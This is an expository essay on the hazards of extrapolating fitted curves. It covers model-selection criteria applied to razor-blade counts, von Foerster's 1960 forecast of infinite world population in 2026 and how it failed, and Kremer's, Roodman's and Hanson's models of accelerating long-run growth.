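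For a curve fitted by least squares with normally distributed errors, the formula becomes n ln(S/n) + 2k, apart from a constant that is the same for every curve. Here n is the number of data points and S is the sum of squared misses. Estimating the error variance, which measures the spread of the errors, adds one to k. For each type of curve, the table uses the constants that minimize S for the blade counts.

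| Type of curve | S | k | AIC | Small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.14 | 3 | −1.4 | 24 |
| Hyperbola, C/(t₀ − t) | 0.36 | 3 | −7.2 | 24 |
| Hyperbola plus a constant, b + C/(t₀ − t) | 0.12 | 4 | −10.7 | 40/0 |
| Polynomial with terms up to t⁴ | 0 | 6 | minus infinity | −42 |

By AIC alone, the polynomial that gives minus 11 blades in 1923 is the best curve by an infinite margin. It passes through every data point, so the estimated error variance falls to zero and the likelihood grows without limit, which no finite penalty can offset. AIC doesn't prevent this overfitting because Akaike derived the penalty for large samples. If the polynomial is excluded, AIC selects the hyperbola with an added constant, whose best-fitting pole is in 2016.

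*Corrected Akaike information criterion* (Soch, 2022) gives the term added to AIC for small samples as (2k² + 2k)/(n − k − 1), citing Hurvich and Tsai (1989). For five razors and a curve with two constants, k is 3 once the error variance is included, and the correction is 24. That is larger than any of the differences in AIC it is supposed to refine. For a curve with three constants, k is 4, so the denominator is 5 − 4 − 1 = 0 and there is no corrected value. A forecaster who forgets to count the error variance will use k = 3 here, get 24, and not notice the mistake. For the polynomial, k is 6, so the denominator is negative and the correction lowers the AIC by 42 instead of raising it.

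The correction is also meant for larger samples. Bartoń's *AICc*, a documentation page for a widely used statistics package, repeats the advice to apply it whenever there are fewer than 40 data points for each estimated constant. A hyperbola with an added constant would need 160 launches before the correction could be dropped. According to *Correcting the corrected AIC*, Hurvich and Tsai also assumed in their derivation that the candidates include the true model. Nobody has reason to think that a hyperbola or an exponential is the true model of what Gillette's and Schick's marketing departments will do.

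The razor data may not contain the kind of error that curve fitting assumes. Norton's *Simplicity as a Surrogate* points out that curve fitting normally presupposes a true curve with noise added, and gives a case where this is false. The share of prime numbers up to x is roughly 1/(ln x − a), and for x between 10 and 100 the best value of a is 0.41. But the primes contain no noise, so the curve is only a convenient summary of them. Blade counts are exact too. The Fusion has five blades, and a curve that gives 4.28 has not removed an error from the data. The curve might still be a useful approximation, but the argument from overfitting no longer explains why it should predict well.

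### The trick of freezing the constants

Forster and Sober noticed that their own approach faces the *sub-family problem*. AIC penalizes adjustable constants, but a forecaster can fit a complicated curve, fix its constants at the best values, and present the result as a hypothesis with nothing left to adjust.

The hyperbola 1 + 36/(2015 − t) shows how well this works. Suppose someone proposes this curve with 1, 36 and 2015 as fixed numbers. Only the error variance is then left to estimate, so k drops to 1. The fixed curve fits the data slightly worse than the best-fitting curve of the same type, but its AIC is much better, at −15.5 compared with −10.7. The small-sample correction, which was 40/0, becomes 1.3.

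*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* sensibly argues that trading fit against simplicity works only among models that one has some reason to consider apart from the data at hand. Nobody would have thought of 36 and 2015 without looking at the five launches, so the frozen hyperbola should not be among the candidates. The criterion is therefore not enough by itself, because someone must first use knowledge of the subject to decide which curves deserve consideration. The same restriction would have excluded the polynomial, and anyone who wants to include a hyperbola needs a reason other than its fit.

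### Simple on which scale?

A curve's simplicity also depends on the variables used. A hyperbola is curved when we plot N but straight when we plot 1/N, and an exponential is straight when we plot ln N. The hyperbola's pole, where N becomes infinite, is unremarkable to someone who thinks in terms of 1/N, the fraction of a razor per blade, because it is just where a falling line crosses zero. This is a milder version of the grue problem, since each scale makes a different continuation look natural.

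Defenders of Akaike's criterion can correctly reply that k is not arbitrary, because it does not depend on the scale. The hyperbola has two constants whether one writes it in N or in 1/N. But the exponential also has two, so k does not help one choose between a curve with a pole and one without. The scale also still affects which errors are large, which is why fitting the same hyperbola on different scales gave poles in 2026 and 2037.

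Norton gives a cleaner demonstration, using data that lie almost exactly on the line y = x, with x between 0 and 0.9. Norton then replaces x with z, the angle whose sine is x, so that the true curve becomes y = sin z. Polynomials in z with terms up to z⁴ fit the points well within the range of the data but go wrong immediately outside it. No finite polynomial equals the sine function, so adding more terms would never give the true curve, even though the straight line y = x was correct in the original variable.

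Norton concludes that when people appeal to simplicity, they are relying on background facts that everybody takes for granted. A single line of bird tracks on a beach suggests one bird walking, which is also the simplest explanation. When many tracks cross each other, one bird would still be a simpler explanation than a flock, but people infer a flock because they know how birds behave. If Norton is right, "choose the simpler curve" is good advice where someone has already found the variables that suit the process. Astronomers have found them for the motion of planets, but there is no agreed choice for razor blades or for many of the series that forecasters extend over decades.

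### New data from the same range

Even where AIC works as intended, it estimates accuracy within the range of the data, while a forecaster needs accuracy beyond it. Myrvold and Harper stress that Akaike's theorem concerns a repetition of the same experiment, with new data from the same range as the old. In their example, 100 points scatter around a bell-shaped curve, 10e^(−x²), for x between −1 and 1, and they fit a sum of waves to the points. A constant plus four waves does well, and adding more leads to overfitting, as expected from the theory. Within the range, the fitted curve is almost indistinguishable from the bell-shaped one. But the waves repeat every two units, so at x = 2 the fitted curve is back up near 10, while the bell-shaped curve has fallen to about 0.2.

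Myrvold and Harper's second example uses the six planets known to Isaac Newton. By Kepler's law, the time a planet takes to orbit the sun is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 3/2. They compare this law with a polynomial that fits the six planets extremely closely. If all future data will be repeated measurements of these same planets, the polynomial predicts better than Kepler's law because it comes closer to the actual values. It would predict poorly for a planet at any other distance.

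Newton nevertheless extended the law to distances where there was no planet, and Myrvold and Harper ask what justified that. Newton had shown that Kepler's law holds if the sun pulls everything toward it with a strength that falls with the square of the distance, so each planet's orbit gives a separate measurement of the same pull. Scaled to seven times the Earth's distance, the six measurements are 0.8060, 0.8055, 0.8057, 0.8060, 0.8069 and 0.8120, which agree to within one percent. A rival law could match Newton's at the six distances and do anything in between, but no such set of agreeing measurements would support it. The constants in the polynomial don't measure anything, so there is no reason to expect them to work at other distances.

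This seems to me the best available answer to the problem of infinitely many curves.

It gives a reason to trust one of the curves beyond the range of the data, though it does not prove the others false. Neither the fit nor the number of constants gives such a reason. The razor data fail the same test, because the four pairs of launches give estimates of a single pole date that range from 2018 to 2052.

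Recent work has also weakened the rule that more constants make predictions worse. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called *double descent*, in which prediction error first rises as a model gains constants, then falls again once the model has far more constants than data points. In the paper's example, the data come from a polynomial with terms up to x³, yet a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁰⁰⁰ predicts about as well as one that stops at x³, because the fitting procedure happens to produce a smooth curve. The paper also warns that a simple model built on a wrong assumption can indicate patterns that do not exist. It lists performance in entirely new settings as an open question, so its findings do not justify a forecast of infinity.

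### Testing a curve on later data

A forecaster can partly solve the problem by setting aside some of the data, fitting the curve to the rest, and checking the result against the part set aside. This *held-out test* needs no formula for the penalty, because a curve that merely follows the errors in the fitted data will usually miss the held-out points.

A fair test of a forecast has to hide the latest data, because filling a gap in the middle reveals little about a curve's future. Suppose the forecaster hides the three-blade razor of 1998 and fits straight lines to 1/N (a hyperbola) and to ln N (an exponential) for the other four razors. The hyperbola gives 3.6 blades in 1998 and the exponential gives 3.8, so the test hardly separates them. Now suppose it is 2003 and the later razors do not exist yet. The hyperbola fitted to the first four launches gives 9.6 blades in 2026, and the exponential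 gives 4.6.

The five-blade razor was the first such test. Fitted to the four earlier launches, the hyperbola predicted it for around 2013 and the exponential for around 2033. Gillette launched it in 2006. The hyperbola was much closer, which gave a forecaster in 2006 some reason to take it more seriously. The razors since then also test the curves fitted to all or some of the five launches.

| Curve | Six blades | Seven blades | Blades in 2026 |
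|---|---|---|---|
| 60/(2018 − t) | 2008 | 2009 | past the pole |
| 1 + 36/(2015 − t) | 2008 | 2009 | past the pole |
| 133.6/(2037.2 − t) | 2015 | 2018 | 11.9 |
| Exponential | 2035 | 2046 | 5.3 |
| Actual | 2012 | 2015 | 7 (record) |

The curve that best fitted the original launches, with its pole in 2015, was among the first to fail. The exponential had the worst fit of the four and is closest to the record in 2026, though it placed the six-blade razor more than 20 years too late. In 2015 the hyperbola with its pole in 2037 was still closest, giving six blades when the record had just reached seven, so a forecaster who stopped testing then would have kept the wrong curve.

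Held-out tests are easy to spoil. If a forecaster tries 50 curves on the hidden data and reports the winner, the hidden data have become part of the fit. The safest course is to publish one curve with all its constants and wait for new data. The 1960 population forecast was published this way. *End of the world in 2026?* plots the population figures from before and after that forecast in different colors, so readers can see which points test the curve.

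Waiting for more data has a further drawback when the forecast is a singularity, because almost all of the growth that makes the forecast interesting comes after any data that could have tested it. The hyperbola with its pole in 2037 passes 100 blades only in late 2035, and 1,000 about seven weeks before the pole. Later data can refute such a curve decades in advance, as they did with the razors. But if a curve has fit all the data so far, it has done so only at levels where an ordinary exponential might have fit nearly as well.

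## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in 2026

In November 1960, the journal Science published a hyperbola for world population that reaches infinity in 2026. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, had fitted it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They gave a reason to expect hyperbolic growth, which nobody has done for razor blades, so a critic has to do more than list other curves that fit well and then failed.

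### From cooperation to a pole

Von Foerster and colleagues started from the simplest model of a population. If N is the number of people and a is yearly births per person minus yearly deaths per person, the number added each year is

dN/dt = aN.

If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. Setting a = a₀ − a₁N gives a logistic curve, which fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

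The authors thought that people might be different because they can communicate. Flies can only compete with each other, but people form coalitions, and in the limit humanity would act like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition might cope better with hazards and live better, in which case a would rise with N. They proposed

a = a₀N^(1/k),

leaving a₀ and k to be found from the data. Putting this into the first equation gives

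dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

The equation is easiest to solve by following N^(−1/k) instead of N. Its rate of change is −(1/k)N^(−1/k − 1) times dN/dt. The powers of N cancel, which leaves −a₀/k, a constant. So N^(−1/k) falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero at some date t₀, and at that date N is infinite. With τ for the time remaining, t₀ − t, the solution is

N = K/τ^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k.

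If k is 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola. The growth rate is k/τ, and the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ, or about half the time remaining. (The paper prints 0.445τ for the fitted curve, but its own formula gives 0.503τ.)

Any positive k produces a pole, so the assumption about cooperation guaranteed that population in the model would become infinite at some date, and the data could only be used to estimate that date.

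### Twenty-four estimates

The authors searched the literature for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, threw out those that seemed to be copied from one another, and kept 24. Least squares gave these constants:

| Constant | Fitted value | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pole date, t₀ | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| K | 1.79 × 10¹¹ | ± 0.14 × 10¹¹ |
| k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The root mean square deviation, a measure of the typical error, was about 7 percent. Von Foerster and his colleagues had expected a, the growth per head, to depend only weakly on N, the number of people. But the exponent 1/k is 1.01, so a came out almost exactly proportional to N.

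The paper's title gives the pole as Friday, 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke, as many others do, but the fitted value of 2026.87 does fall within a day of 13 November. This may have been luck, or the authors may have adjusted something in the fit until it gave the birthday, which would have been easy with a margin of five and a half years.

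"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" playfully claims that Charlemagne, with the equation and the population figures of his time, could have dated doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have dated it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. The paper puts its own margin at about 10 years, because in 1960 the forecast required extrapolating only 4 percent beyond the last data point.

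The 4 percent figure is the time left in 1958 divided by the 1,958 years since the start of the calendar. It would have been over 100 percent if the count had started in 1900. The curve doubles about five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times after that. An error of 300 years in Charlemagne's day was about a quarter of the time then remaining. The error was also about a quarter of the remaining time for Elizabeth, an eighth for Napoleon and a seventh in 1960, so most of the gain in precision came from the date getting closer.

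Newer estimates weaken the claim about Elizabeth. Yakovenko fitted world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and needed two curves, which meet in 1693. Both start out almost exponential and end in a pole, but the earlier curve has its pole in the year 3130. A well-informed adviser fitting that curve around 1600 would have missed 2026 by about 1,100 years, ten times the error allowed in the 1960 paper. For the year 1, the earlier curve gives about 190 million people, while the 1960 formula gives 95 million. So the hyperbola describes the last few centuries well but not the two millennia in the paper's subtitle. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, interviewed in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, likewise called the agreement extraordinary from 1600 to about the middle of the 20th century.

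Von Foerster and colleagues ran their formula backward for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and about 15,000 twelve million years ago. It puts the first human (N = 1) about 200 billion years ago, although the highest estimate they could cite for the age of the universe was 24 billion years. They explained that such small, scattered populations could hardly communicate, so the assumption behind the equation loses its meaning. Their explanation is fair, but it means the law holds only under certain conditions, and they did not ask whether those conditions might also stop holding after 1960.

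### The formula against the census

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates (2024 revision), in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 55% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | more than three times too high |

For three decades the forecast was, if anything, too low. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reports the historian Alan MacEachern's view that it also did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. *Science* published two checks on the forecast in those years, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Stuart Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987), both listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*.

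MacEachern says population fell behind the formula in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had population ahead in 1994. On current estimates, it fell behind between mid-1993 and mid-1994, so the two accounts hardly differ.

The actual growth rate fell below the formula's in the 1970s, long before the population total did. World population rose from 3 billion in 1960 to 4 billion in 1974, or 2.1 percent a year, when the formula required only 1.7 percent. From 1974 to 1987, when it reached 5 billion, it grew 1.7 percent a year and the formula required 2.1 percent. Because the earlier growth had put population ahead of the curve, the total stayed above it until 1993. To anyone who compared only the totals in 1987, the forecast would have still looked accurate a decade or more after growth had slowed below the rate it required.

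A plain exponential would have been more accurate over the long run. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, noted that population was passing 4 billion and at its current rate would double twice, to about 15 billion, by 2050. Keyfitz, a demographer at Harvard, was calculating what that rate implied, not predicting that it would last. Still, the calculation gives just under 9 billion for 2020, about 11 percent above the actual population.

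### Demographers object

Demographers criticized the forecast before data could test it. Angry letters to *Science* called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as Popular Science (2026) recounts. In 1961 Ansley Coale, a leading population researcher, wrote that most demographers had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the reply was that the equation was meant to show that human population growth depends on more than fertility and mortality, which might be enough to explain growth in fruit flies, and that a physicist could help Coale with the mathematics if he was still confused.

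A year later Harold Dorn wrote in the same journal that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", a line quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Von Foerster and colleagues replied with another letter on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". Dorn was right that the forecast was unreliable, but this took thirty years to show, and population was above the forecast curve throughout that time.

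Other critics pointed out, as The Week notes, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The argument is sound, but it rules out the formula's predictions only from the spring of 2025, when the doubling time drops below nine months and the predicted population is about 120 billion. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death", but the formula leaves at least one square meter of land per person until about 11 hours before the predicted population becomes infinite.

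The paper's own figures imply a much tighter limit. According to the paper, holding population steady would have meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Births must therefore have been about twice deaths, making the growth rate about half the birth rate. If people had stopped dying and the birth rate had stayed the same, the growth rate would have doubled and then risen no further. On the hyperbola, the growth rate doubles by 1993, when half the time from 1960 to 2026 has passed. After that, even a population with no deaths would have needed a birth rate that rose every year to stay on the curve.

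A critic could have done this calculation in 1960. It could not have predicted when growth would slow, but it would have ruled out the forecast's final 33 years unless someone could explain why birth rates would soar.

### What von Foerster meant by it

MacEachern's archival work makes it harder to treat the paper as either a straight forecast or a hoax. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and MacEachern finds the same stagecraft in the article. An earlier draft had humanity "choke" to death, which the authors changed to the funnier "squeezed." Von Foerster never admitted in print that any of it was a joke, and he alone wrote the replies to critics that appeared under all three names.

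He also misunderstood a letter that Science sent him and planned to print. He took it for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke.

Contemporaries disagreed about how seriously to take von Foerster. Science News (1960) ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* without qualification, but Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem. Some people later took the forecast literally when it suited their arguments. According to The Week, a chemical industry witness cited the paper to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963, arguing that pesticides would be needed to feed so many people. In 1971 the paper was cited in a US Supreme Court abortion case as proof that the government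 had no compelling reason to favor more births.

The text supports Time's reading best. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and its last part discusses how to prevent such growth. Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat does temperature, by reducing the average family to just over two children. They listed existing proposals, including taxes on larger families and other legislation. They also mentioned emigration into space, on the condition that the travelers not be allowed to return.

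It is less clear how much compulsion von Foerster had in mind. MacEachern found a letter written to him in November 1960 by a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in Time. She had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age, and she told him that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had. He kept both letters until his death some forty years later. MacEachern doesn't claim that the exchange settles von Foerster's intentions, but found nothing in his papers that favored coercion.

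If the paper was a warning, humanity's survival past 13 November does not count against it in the same way. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" held in Vienna that day, where speakers recalled that alarming forecasts about the ozone layer had led governments to act, which prevented the predicted damage. Governments restricted ozone-damaging chemicals because of those warnings, but there is little sign that the 1960 Science paper led anyone to have fewer children. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that birth rates would probably have fallen even without the harsh population policies of China and India.

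"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years. Anyone who defends its growth law as true "if nothing changes" would still have to explain why the curve required birth rates to rise after 1993.

### Fewer deaths, then fewer births

Population growth accelerated in the centuries before 1960 mainly because fewer people died young. Spears credits sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease, and says families were not having many more children than before. But death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the *demographic transition*. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until birth rates fall too, and then growth slows.

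World population growth was fastest in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and that nobody at the time knew the peak had come. Spears is more critical, saying population experts already understood why growth could not keep accelerating. Both can be right, because experts could know that deaths cannot fall below zero without knowing when births would start to fall too.

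From then on, the formula's growth rate kept rising while the actual rate fell. The formula gives a rate of 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2.7 percent in 1990 and 14 percent in 2020, when the actual rate was about 1 percent. Ediev remarked that people had installed the peoplo-stat themselves, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave a broader account in a 2019 essay. He described population growth as a loop in which more people come up with more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The economist Michael Kremer had formally modeled a similar loop in 1993. The last step stopped working when richer families no longer used extra resources to have more children. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but they didn't come up with ideas. Alexander pointed out that the world economy's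 doubling time had also been shrinking for most of history and stopped shrinking around 1960, so a singularity that had seemed to be coming was "cancelled". He thought AI might restore the loop, since money could then buy more researchers.

Alexander labeled parts of the essay very speculative, and it attributes more to the 1960 paper than the paper contains. The paper's equation has no term for ideas or food, only N, the population, and its argument was about coalitions. Alexander also wrote that population left its path in 1961, which is true only in the sense that the growth rate was about to peak. Population was still gaining on the curve for another decade or so.

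The more serious problem is that falling death rates would have stopped speeding up growth even if family size had never changed. As fewer people died early, there were fewer early deaths left to prevent, and even abundant food would not let each new generation grow up in a year or two. In Alexander's version, the loop ran until people chose to have fewer children. His explanation is still useful because it identifies something the curve left out. A forecaster who had asked in 1960 whether prosperity would always mean more children could have looked at countries where it already did not.

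Ediev takes a middle position. He thinks the curve may have matched the data for so long because of a real feedback, in which larger populations produced knowledge that improved survival, but that this feedback could not keep accelerating growth indefinitely. According to the Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall says in an essay in Science that the error was to treat temporary demographic changes as a permanent law.

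Birchenall warned against extrapolating falling birth rates in the same way, and gave a new doomsday date of 5 May 3108, when the planet would be empty if Japan's natural decrease of 0.77 percent a year applied everywhere. That date doesn't follow from a constant rate of decline, which would leave about two million people alive then and the last person alive until around the year 5000. The warning still holds, because a shrinking population won't necessarily follow its current trend any more than a growing one will.

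### Refitting the pole

People kept fitting the hyperbola after 1960, and the pole moved. Yakovenko describes a fit by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used data up to 2000 and tried three pole dates: 2030 (k = 0.88), 2040 (k = 1.01) and 2050 (k = 1.14). The data could do little to distinguish between them.

Yakovenko himself prefers 2030. He plots 1/N against the date and finds that the straight line for 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in that year. After 2000 the points rise above the line. To follow them he changes the formula to

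1/N = √[((2030 − t)/C)² + (1/N_max)²],

with C about 263 billion and N_max = 8.23 billion people. (This is a slightly simplified version that holds for recent centuries.) Long before 2030 the first term dominates and the curve is almost a hyperbola. Close to 2030 the second term takes over and stops 1/N from reaching zero. Infinity becomes a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030, after which population falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

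The new curve follows the data closely from 1700 to 2023, but Popular Science put world population at around 8.3 billion in October 2026, above the curve's predicted maximum and still rising. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures, but population would pass the maximum on those figures too, just later. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

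The formula predicts a collapse after 2030 because it squares the distance from that date, so it gives the same population 32 years after 2030 as 32 years before. This prediction isn't based on any information about births or deaths. Rounding off the pole differently gives a different future. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza assumed that the yearly increase, rather than the population itself, would peak at the pole date, so his model has population leveling off at a high plateau. Yakovenko objects that this would put the pole at about 2000 or 2007, too early for the straight line in 1/N. Even the choice of 2030 depends on the rounding. He finds that poles in 2040 and 2050 fit well up to 2000 and fail afterward only when combined with his square root.

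The formula for a hyperbola through two points makes it easier to see what a refitted pole means. The table applies the formula to the years in which, according to Popular Science, world population passed various milestones.

| Milestones | Pole date |
|---|---|
| 1 billion (about 1800) and 2 billion (1927) | 2054 |
| 2 billion (1927) and 4 billion (1974) | 2021 |
| 4 billion (1974) and 5 billion (1987) | 2039 |
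| 5 billion (1987) and 8 billion (2022) | 2080 |

The time left before the pole on such a hyperbola is 1 divided by the growth rate, so a rate of 2 percent always puts the pole 50 years away. If population follows the hyperbola, its growth rate rises just fast enough to keep the pole's date fixed. If growth is exponential, the calculated date moves one year later every year, and if the growth rate falls, the date moves later even faster.

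World population has been in this last situation for about half a century. At the present growth rate, a little under 0.9 percent a year, a new fit to the latest figures alone would put the pole in the 2140s. That date depends only on the growth rate and will change when the rate does. Yakovenko's date of 2030 is earlier because his straight line was fitted to the three centuries before 2000, so it reflects how fast population used to grow.

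## Long-run economic growth and lists of milestones

The 1960 hyperbola failed, but two economists have defended accelerating growth more seriously than von Foerster did. Michael Kremer explained why more people should have meant faster growth. David Roodman applied the claim to economic output instead of population, and output growth slowed less than population growth when birth rates fell.

### More people, more ideas

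Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from a peculiarity of ideas. Only one farmer can use a plow at a time, but any number can use its design, and inventing it costs the same however many do. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. So Kremer assumed that the level of technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to population, p:

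growth rate of A = g·p,

where g is research productivity per person.

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. The amount of land is fixed, so output is A·p^α, with α below 1, and each extra worker adds less than the last. Income per person is then A·p^(α − 1). Population rises or falls until income returns to the level at which births and deaths balance. To keep income at that level, p^(1 − α) must rise in step with A, which makes the growth rate of population 1/(1 − α) times that of technology. Putting the two assumptions together gives

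growth rate of p = g·p/(1 − α).

A growth rate proportional to size produces a hyperbola.

Kremer tested this on 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. The growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people. A straight line accounted for 92 percent of the variation, or 62 percent when Kremer gave longer intervals more weight. The slope implies a hyperbola with C at about 191 billion, close to the 179 billion in the 1960 paper. If the hyperbola starts from the 1960 population, it reaches infinity in 2023.

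The close fit depends heavily on the last two centuries, when both population and its growth rate were far higher than before. Kremer's table has 170 million people in the year 1. Starting from that figure, a hyperbola with the same slope reaches infinity around 1124, two centuries before the Black Death. So the growth rate cannot have stayed proportional to population, unless earlier disasters held growth well below the line for a thousand years.

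Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on a time series. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from each other. If more people produce more inventions, the largest regions should have been the most advanced when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
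| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. If technology had nothing to do with size, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. This is suggestive, but larger landmasses also have more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order. The model matches population densities less well. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, it needs a response to population more than six times as strong as the one in the time series, though Kremer attributes part of the gap to the poor starting figures. Even then, it predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas.

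Kremer did not forecast a singularity. In the full version of the model, population cannot adjust to technology instantly, so income slowly rises as inventions come faster. At high incomes people have fewer children, so population growth slows. The hyperbola describes only the period when better technology mainly increased the population.

### Roodman's random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a similar equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought output was a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate. In 1990 dollars, the series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (an estimated 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

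The accompanying technical paper, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, sets out the model. Leaving out the technicalities, it is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shocks,

where y is output, s measures how strongly output feeds further growth, and δ is a constant that allows for losses such as forgotten skills. B corresponds to 1/k in the 1960 equation. If it is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is above zero, the curve has a pole unless shocks or losses prevent it.

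In Roodman's model, a shock changes output itself, and all later growth starts from the changed level, so a plague can delay every later invention. In ordinary curve fitting, each data point has its own error, and an error in 1350 has no effect on the curve in 1400. Roodman used his model to simulate thousands of alternative histories, and in one of them the economy exploded by 3000 BC. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

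The best estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite was about 1 in 10^69. The median date for output becoming infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. As with the razor curves, that range assumes the equation has the right form.

Roodman also drew a simple power-law curve that goes to infinity in 2047. It passes close to the whole series, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples along it. But it can match the level of output while badly missing the growth rate. Its two published values, $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, imply growth of about 6.4 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew 3.7 percent a year. For 2026 the curve gives 8.5 percent growth and output of about $133 trillion, while growth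 of 3 percent a year from 2019 would give about $90 trillion.

The estimated date of the pole also shifts with the data. When Roodman ended the series in 2000 as a robustness check, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, which is close to the year-for-year delay that exponential growth produces. When Roodman fitted the same model to population, the median date was 2175.

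Roodman tested the model's fit himself by fitting it only to the data before each date and checking where the actual figure fell among the simulated ones. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. The model assumes that shocks are independent, which would mix high and low results together. Three high results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution was a break with earlier history, and the low ones suggest that growth stopped accelerating at some point after it.

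Roodman does not expect infinite output. He gives three reasons why the equation must fail near the pole. Real inventions arrive in steps and take time to spread, while in the equation they arrive in infinitely many tiny steps and spread at once. People change how much they invest and consume when circumstances change. And production needs energy and natural resources. When he extended a related model to include a resource that economic activity depletes, output shot up and then collapsed.

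So he reads the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run and could explode or implode. He names AI as the likeliest cause of an explosion. He also puts the burden of proof on those who expect steady growth. Standard growth models produce it because their designers assume that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. But richer societies can and do invest more in technology, and once a model includes this, steady growth becomes hard to explain. This is a good reason not to treat 3 percent growth as a law of nature. However, neither this argument nor the claim of instability provides a date for any change, and instability could mean either a boom or a collapse.

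### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead described world output since two million BC as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. His preferred version has three periods.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
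| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

An extra constant for each transition determines how suddenly one mode takes over from another. Farming replaced hunting quickly, perhaps because the two competed for land. Industry developed alongside farming and made it more productive, so that transition has been slow. In another version, Hanson added four exponentials. The sum had an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004.

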